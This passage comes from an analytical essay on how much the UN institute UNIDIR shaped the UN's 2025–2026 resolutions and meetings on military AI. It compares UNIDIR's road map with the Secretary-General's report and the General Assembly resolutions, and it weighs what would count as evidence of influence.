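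The plan would not satisfy Iran, which preferred binding arrangements to voluntary norms, or Russia, which thought it premature to discuss either norms of "responsible" use or new restrictions.

In July 2025, after the Secretary-General's report had appeared, UNIDIR published a revised edition, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025). Its executive summary adds that voluntary norms could provide "a solid foundation for future multilateral instruments". This gives the norms a more active role in preparing later agreements, but still leaves open whether those agreements would be binding.

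UNIDIR's accounts don't settle whether money from the resolution's sponsors supported its work on AI, but the July edition's acknowledgements name the Netherlands, the Republic of Korea, Germany and Microsoft among the funders of the programme that produced the study. The road map's gradual approach is close to Dutch and Korean policy, but UNIDIR went further than several of its funders on the need for a new UN process. Germany thought existing processes provided "an excellent framework", and neither the Dutch nor the Korean reply asked for a new UN body. Switzerland, another funder, wanted a sustained UN process. A regular place for companies in the talks would suit Microsoft, but many states also asked for this. The comparison gives no sign that UNIDIR simply repeated what its donors wanted, but it cannot show whether they influenced what UNIDIR chose to study.

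### Speaking to the UN or for it

The Secretary-General's report is dated 5 June 2025 and has 151 pages. Although UNIDIR is a UN institute, UNODA printed its contribution in the second annex under "Scientific community", together with entries from a research project at the Australian National University and a group of European universities and institutes. The only entry under "International and regional organizations" is from the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights.

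A reader could easily miss the distinction because the annex is part of an official UN document, and the full submission has UNIDIR's letterhead and its address at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters. The July edition carries the same kind of disclaimer as the Scenario Compendium, but the version filed for the report does not. The call for a UN process endorses a policy, in the sense used in the first section, but it is safest to attribute it to the six UNIDIR researchers who submitted it, and it was not UN policy at the time.

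The annexed version of UNIDIR's submission takes up about four pages, and UNODA keeps the full 31-page text in its online document library. The annex has room for little more than the full text's executive summary, so delegates who wanted the reasoning behind each of the ten steps had to look for the longer version.

The report's survey of initiatives mentions UNIDIR once, noting that states had taken part in activities organized by UNODA and UNIDIR. Of the 30 national replies from Argentina to Ukraine, only Germany's names the institute. Germany said that it funds UNIDIR's research and belongs to a UNIDIR expert network on the governance of military AI. Both statements are evidence of a working relationship, but neither credits UNIDIR with a particular idea.

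### The Secretary-General's conclusions

The Secretary-General's own conclusions overlap with UNIDIR's road map in several places.

| Subject | UNIDIR's road map | Secretary-General's conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| UN process | States should establish one | States should take concrete steps towards one |
| Principles and norms | Core principles, then voluntary norms | Shared understandings, with no proposed set of norms |
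| Confidence-building measures | Global and regional | Regional and subregional |
| Outside participation | A regular part in UN discussions | Particularly important for AI |
| Capacity-building | A coherent global programme | Encouraged, so that all states can take part |
| Nuclear weapons | No recommendation | Humans, not machines, should decide on any use |

The two texts are most alike on the UN process. The Secretary-General recommended that states move towards a "dedicated and inclusive process" at the Assembly's next session, which is nearly what UNIDIR had asked for. Russia opposed any additional forum, but other states had also asked for a process of this kind. Singapore favoured an open-ended working group, which every member state can join, and Egypt wanted a single platform under the UN, so the Secretary-General could have reached this recommendation from the states' replies alone.

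Where the texts differ, the Secretary-General is usually more willing to judge. He called machines with the power to take human lives "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant", while UNIDIR only noted his firm position and described the wider debate. He also left out the most distinctive part of UNIDIR's road map, the progression from core principles to voluntary norms, so he or his officials drew on it selectively, if at all.

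## Briefings, meetings and the question of influence

In a June 2025 report, the Secretary-General recommended a UN process on military AI. The General Assembly took a cautious step towards one on 1 December 2025, when it adopted resolution 80/58, which set up a three-day meeting in Geneva known as the informal exchanges. Delegations would discuss the report's conclusions, existing and emerging proposals for norms, and what to do next. The Netherlands, presenting the draft resolution in the First Committee, said the text followed the report and consultations with states, according to an automatic UN transcript.

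The Assembly opened the meeting to all states, international and regional organizations, the Red Cross, academics, campaigners and companies. It asked UNODA to support the meeting and write a factual summary for the First Committee. The resolution acknowledges "United Nations entities" but does not name UNIDIR, which could take part but had no official task.

### The votes against resolution 80/58

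The resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* lists the opponents as Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The United States, which had voted for the 2024 resolution, objected that the new text started down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance of the technology. It also argued that settling the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty.

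Some of the support was qualified. India voted in favour but abstained on two paragraphs. Its Permanent Mission to the UN explained in *India's Explanations of Vote* (2025) that India holds that humanitarian law governs armed conflict, does not accept obligations under human rights law there, and does not consider human rights law a subject for the First Committee.

Resolution 80/58 also won a large majority partly because it called for so little. At the same meeting, states voted on a text demanding that humans keep control over nuclear weapons command systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations reported that it passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. France and the United Kingdom voted against it, although they had not opposed resolution 80/58.

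### UNIDIR's work between votes

UNIDIR gives quarterly briefings to the regional groups in which states from the same part of the world coordinate their positions. Small missions that cannot follow every subject may get much of their information from these briefings.

UNIDIR also holds side events alongside the First Committee's official sessions. The timing is useful because delegates are then comparing drafts and deciding how to vote. UNIDIR (2024) keeps a public list of these events, which it updated on 9 October 2026, three weeks before the committee voted on that year's military AI resolution. Other organizations also hold events during the sessions. HCSS, a Dutch research centre, describes one at which the Global Commission on REAIM, a body of experts that the Netherlands launched, presented its recommendations. The UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs and several ambassadors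 spoke there.

UNIDIR's most extensive work of this kind concerns the REAIM summits. Five regional consultations on responsible military AI took place in 2025, and Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR attended them all. The resulting report, *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026), appeared in February 2026, the month the third summit met in A Coruña, Spain. The Republic of Korea and Spain funded the report.

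This work gives UNIDIR unusually broad knowledge of the views of governments outside the main military powers. It also makes UNIDIR's influence harder to trace, because a researcher who has listened to officials in five regions will naturally write recommendations that many of them recognize.

### UNIDIR at the informal exchanges

The exchanges took place on 15–17 June 2026. UNODA's agenda, *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), divides them into 13 sessions, which covered definitions and each stage of an AI system's life, then nuclear, chemical and biological risks, and finally capacity-building and next steps. Most sessions began with short talks by invited speakers. Apart from UNODA and the two sponsoring governments, UNIDIR was the only organization with speakers in two sessions.

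Afina spoke on the first afternoon about current developments, alongside a researcher from the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy and a director of HAVELSAN, a Turkish defence company. UNODA had asked participants to consider which developments matter most to armed forces, whether AI could help protect civilians, and how it might lead to an arms race or a miscalculation.

Giacomo Persi Paoli was the only listed speaker in the one-hour session on normative proposals on the final day. *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026) reports that Persi Paoli argued states should build on the frameworks they had already developed for AI in general rather than start from scratch. It does not report what Afina said. Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta work for the campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International.

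Persi Paoli's argument closely follows the road map in UNIDIR's 2025 submission, which advised states to borrow principles they had already accepted elsewhere. Joris and colleagues take the argument further than UNIDIR does, using it to criticize the habit of treating military AI as a separate domain. They want states to apply human rights law to the collection of data as well as to attacks. For example, if an army trained a system on records from mass surveillance, that would raise questions about the right to privacy before anyone used the system in a war. In the same session, Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) described human rights law as binding in peace and war, and throughout the life of an AI system, a view India had rejected seven months earlier.

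The last long session was on what the UN should do next about the norms. UNODA's head and officials from the two sponsors introduced it, and no speaker from UNIDIR was listed, although UNIDIR had a prominent place in the earlier discussion of what the norms might be.

### Who stayed away and what divided the rest

The United States did not attend. Joris and colleagues add that Israel and most of the large technology companies that supply armed forces took no active part, although the agenda listed a speaker from Microsoft. Some of the governments and companies with the most experience of military AI were therefore missing from a discussion about how to govern it.

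Participants disagreed about whether rules should be binding. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that they considered options ranging from a legal ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. Russia firmly opposed binding measures. Many participants warned that AI could speed up combat until too little time remained for human judgment, and many said that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

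Most states wanted a new UN process, and many preferred an open-ended working group, according to Tobias Vestner and Simon Cleobury of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy in *AI in the Military Domain: Multilateralism at a Crossroad* (2026). China supported a new process. Russia said it did not object to a dialogue that worked by consensus and included all the major powers. It proposed the UN Disarmament Commission as the venue, a deliberative body of all UN members, any of which can block a recommendation. Vestner and Cleobury suggest the proposal was perhaps mischievous, because American objections to an agenda item on new technologies had already prevented the Commission from meeting formally that year.

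Vestner and Cleobury think a consensus rule might make the United States and Russia more willing to take part in a new process, since either could block a result it disliked. But consensus would also make binding rules harder to agree on. Under the same rule, the CCW's Review Conference that November agreed only to further talks, with no commitment to binding rules.

### UNIDIR's conference and new centre

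UNIDIR held its Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics on 18 and 19 June, directly after the exchanges. Delegates who had travelled to Geneva could attend both, and companies and researchers had another chance to talk to them. On 17 June, during the exchanges, UNIDIR also launched a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, a permanent platform for research, dialogue and training.

Vestner and Cleobury think the centre could be a useful place for states to talk before and after they set up a new UN process. They add that it cannot replace negotiations between governments. Their employer is also based in Geneva, so they may be inclined to welcome more activity in the city, but they are right about the division of labour. UNIDIR can host a discussion every year without asking the Assembly to renew a mandate, but the participants cannot adopt anything on behalf of states.

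### From the exchanges to the 2026 resolution

By the end of the exchanges, participants broadly agreed that they should meet again, but not on the form the meetings should take. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-jin, proposed that states use the following months to consider options for the Assembly. UNODA's role was to give the First Committee a factual summary of what participants said, so the office had much less room to argue for a particular next step than the Secretary-General had in the conclusions of his 2025 report.

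The sponsors also had a timing problem, because the First Committee would vote in October, before the CCW's members met in November to decide the future of their talks on autonomous weapons. As Vestner and Cleobury saw it, states could either start a new process without knowing whether it would overlap with the CCW talks, or wait and lose momentum.

The sponsors went ahead with their third resolution on military AI, which the First Committee adopted on 30 October 2026 with 171 states in favour, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026), an article on a South Korean government website. This was a vote of the committee, not the full Assembly. The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. The phrase implies more than a single exchange of views, but does not by itself establish whether participants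 will be able to adopt recommendations, or by what rule.

### Comparing the road map with the resolutions

UNIDIR asked states, as the first step of its road map, to set up a multilateral process at the UN with five functions. The table compares this proposal with what states decided in resolution 80/58 about the exchanges, and with the resolution's statement on international law.

| UNIDIR's first step | Resolution 80/58 | Result |
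|---|---|---|
| A UN process on military AI | One three-day meeting, which would also discuss next steps | Partly adopted |
| Agreed core principles | International law applies; states are to discuss proposals for norms | Partly adopted |
| Voluntary norms at a later stage | Open for discussion, with no decision to develop any | Absent |
| Confidence-building measures | None set up, although UNODA put them on the agenda | Absent |
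| A regular part for outsiders | Full participation for companies, academics and civil society | Adopted for one meeting |
| A programme to build capacity | None set up, although UNODA gave the subject a session | Absent |

The 2026 resolution comes closer to the first item, because a structured dialogue is more like the process UNIDIR wanted than a single meeting is. The match remains partial until states settle how long the dialogue will last and what it may produce. A dialogue on responsible use could also lead to principles, norms or confidence-building measures, but agreeing to hold one does not mean adopting UNIDIR's plan for responsible use.

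Two of the matches in the table predate UNIDIR's April 2025 submission. States had already affirmed the role of international law and provided for outside views in resolution 79/239, and the Netherlands and South Korea had been bringing companies and academics to the REAIM summits since 2023. The submission cannot have caused either decision, although UNIDIR's earlier research might have contributed.

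The proposal for a UN process is the most plausible example of UNIDIR's influence. Neither sponsor asked for such a process in its spring 2025 reply, but by the autumn both were proposing a meeting at the UN. UNIDIR had recommended a process in between, but so had the Secretary-General and several other states. The Netherlands credited the Secretary-General's report and its consultations with states, which are enough to explain the change. UNIDIR may have made the idea easier to accept, but the sequence of events doesn't show whether it did.

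### What would count as evidence

Similar wording in two texts proves little about influence here because those involved had so much in common. The sponsors wanted international discussion of responsible military AI before UNIDIR published its road map. UNIDIR had learned from the regional consultations what states were likely to accept. The Global Commission on REAIM was advising many of the same diplomats. If all of them recommended more dialogue, a researcher could not tell from the final wording whose advice had influenced it.

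An unusual idea shared by the road map and a resolution would be stronger evidence of influence than a common one. The best candidate is the road map's progression from core principles to voluntary norms. If a resolution set out that progression in similar words, coincidence would be less likely. The decision to hold the exchanges does not include the progression.

Drafting records could provide even stronger evidence. In a hypothetical case, a draft circulated on 1 October contains nothing about reporting accidents with military AI. UNIDIR briefs the sponsors on 5 October, and a draft dated 8 October includes its proposal for accident reports almost word for word. A researcher could then show a plausible way for UNIDIR to have influenced the text, and that the text changed soon after the briefing. Testimony from the diplomat who made the change would complete the case, especially if the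 diplomat's government did not fund UNIDIR and had no reason to flatter it.

Citations are easier to find but vary in value. A resolution that credited a UNIDIR study would show that states had noticed it, though perhaps only after deciding their positions. Joris and colleagues' use of Persi Paoli's argument is evidence that campaigners found it helpful, but not that delegations did. The keywords for Nguyen's article on the 2026 vote include UNIDIR, which may indicate some connection with the resolution but is not evidence that the institute shaped it.

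### Accounts of UNIDIR's impact

UNIDIR makes fairly modest claims about its meetings. In a report prepared for the June 2026 conference, UNIDIR (2026) says that its 2025 conference "enriched dialogue" and introduced participants to the latest research. UNIDIR is well placed to make these claims about supplying research and bringing people together, but they do not show that anyone changed a national position.

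Outside accounts give UNIDIR a smaller part. Klare describes the exchanges without mentioning the institute. Joris and colleagues mention it once, for Persi Paoli's remarks. Vestner and Cleobury give it the most attention, but they discuss its conference and new centre and do not credit it with persuading states to want a UN process. None of these writers set out to assess UNIDIR, and they would probably have missed any private advice it gave to delegations. Their accounts are therefore better evidence of UNIDIR's visibility than of its influence.

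### One more forum or one main forum

One possible objection to UNIDIR's recommendation is that diplomats already have too many places to discuss AI. *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Afina and Persi Paoli, describes governance initiatives as "mushrooming". They wrote it for the Global Commission on REAIM, one of the new initiatives. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, also found that AI was on the agenda of many forums in 2025, inside and outside the UN. The growth continued in 2026. Kenya announced at the June meetings that it would host a fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027, and in October ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported the launch of another effort.

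Vestner and Cleobury warn of fatigue, since states must also staff UN working groups on subjects such as cybersecurity and outer space. This matters most to the small delegations that UNIDIR tries to help. A mission with two diplomats may have to choose between a UN dialogue, a REAIM consultation and a CCW session, while a large one can send a specialist to each. Governments can also use overlapping forums to avoid a difficult question by saying it belongs in another forum.

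The counterargument is that a general forum could reduce fragmentation if it became the main one. Vestner and Cleobury hope for a "center of gravity" at the UN, with a working group that focuses on particular aspects of military AI. The Asser Institute (2026), a Dutch centre for international law whose researchers attended the exchanges, adds another reason for such a forum: AI systems that support human decisions raise urgent questions that talks on autonomous weapons do not fully cover.

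The reply is convincing about the gap in subject matter but less so as a promise of fewer meetings, because nobody has announced that an existing forum will close when the UN dialogue begins. UNIDIR's researchers recognized the crowding early, and the institute's advice to reuse agreed principles would save delegates some work. But its conference and new centre also compete for their time.
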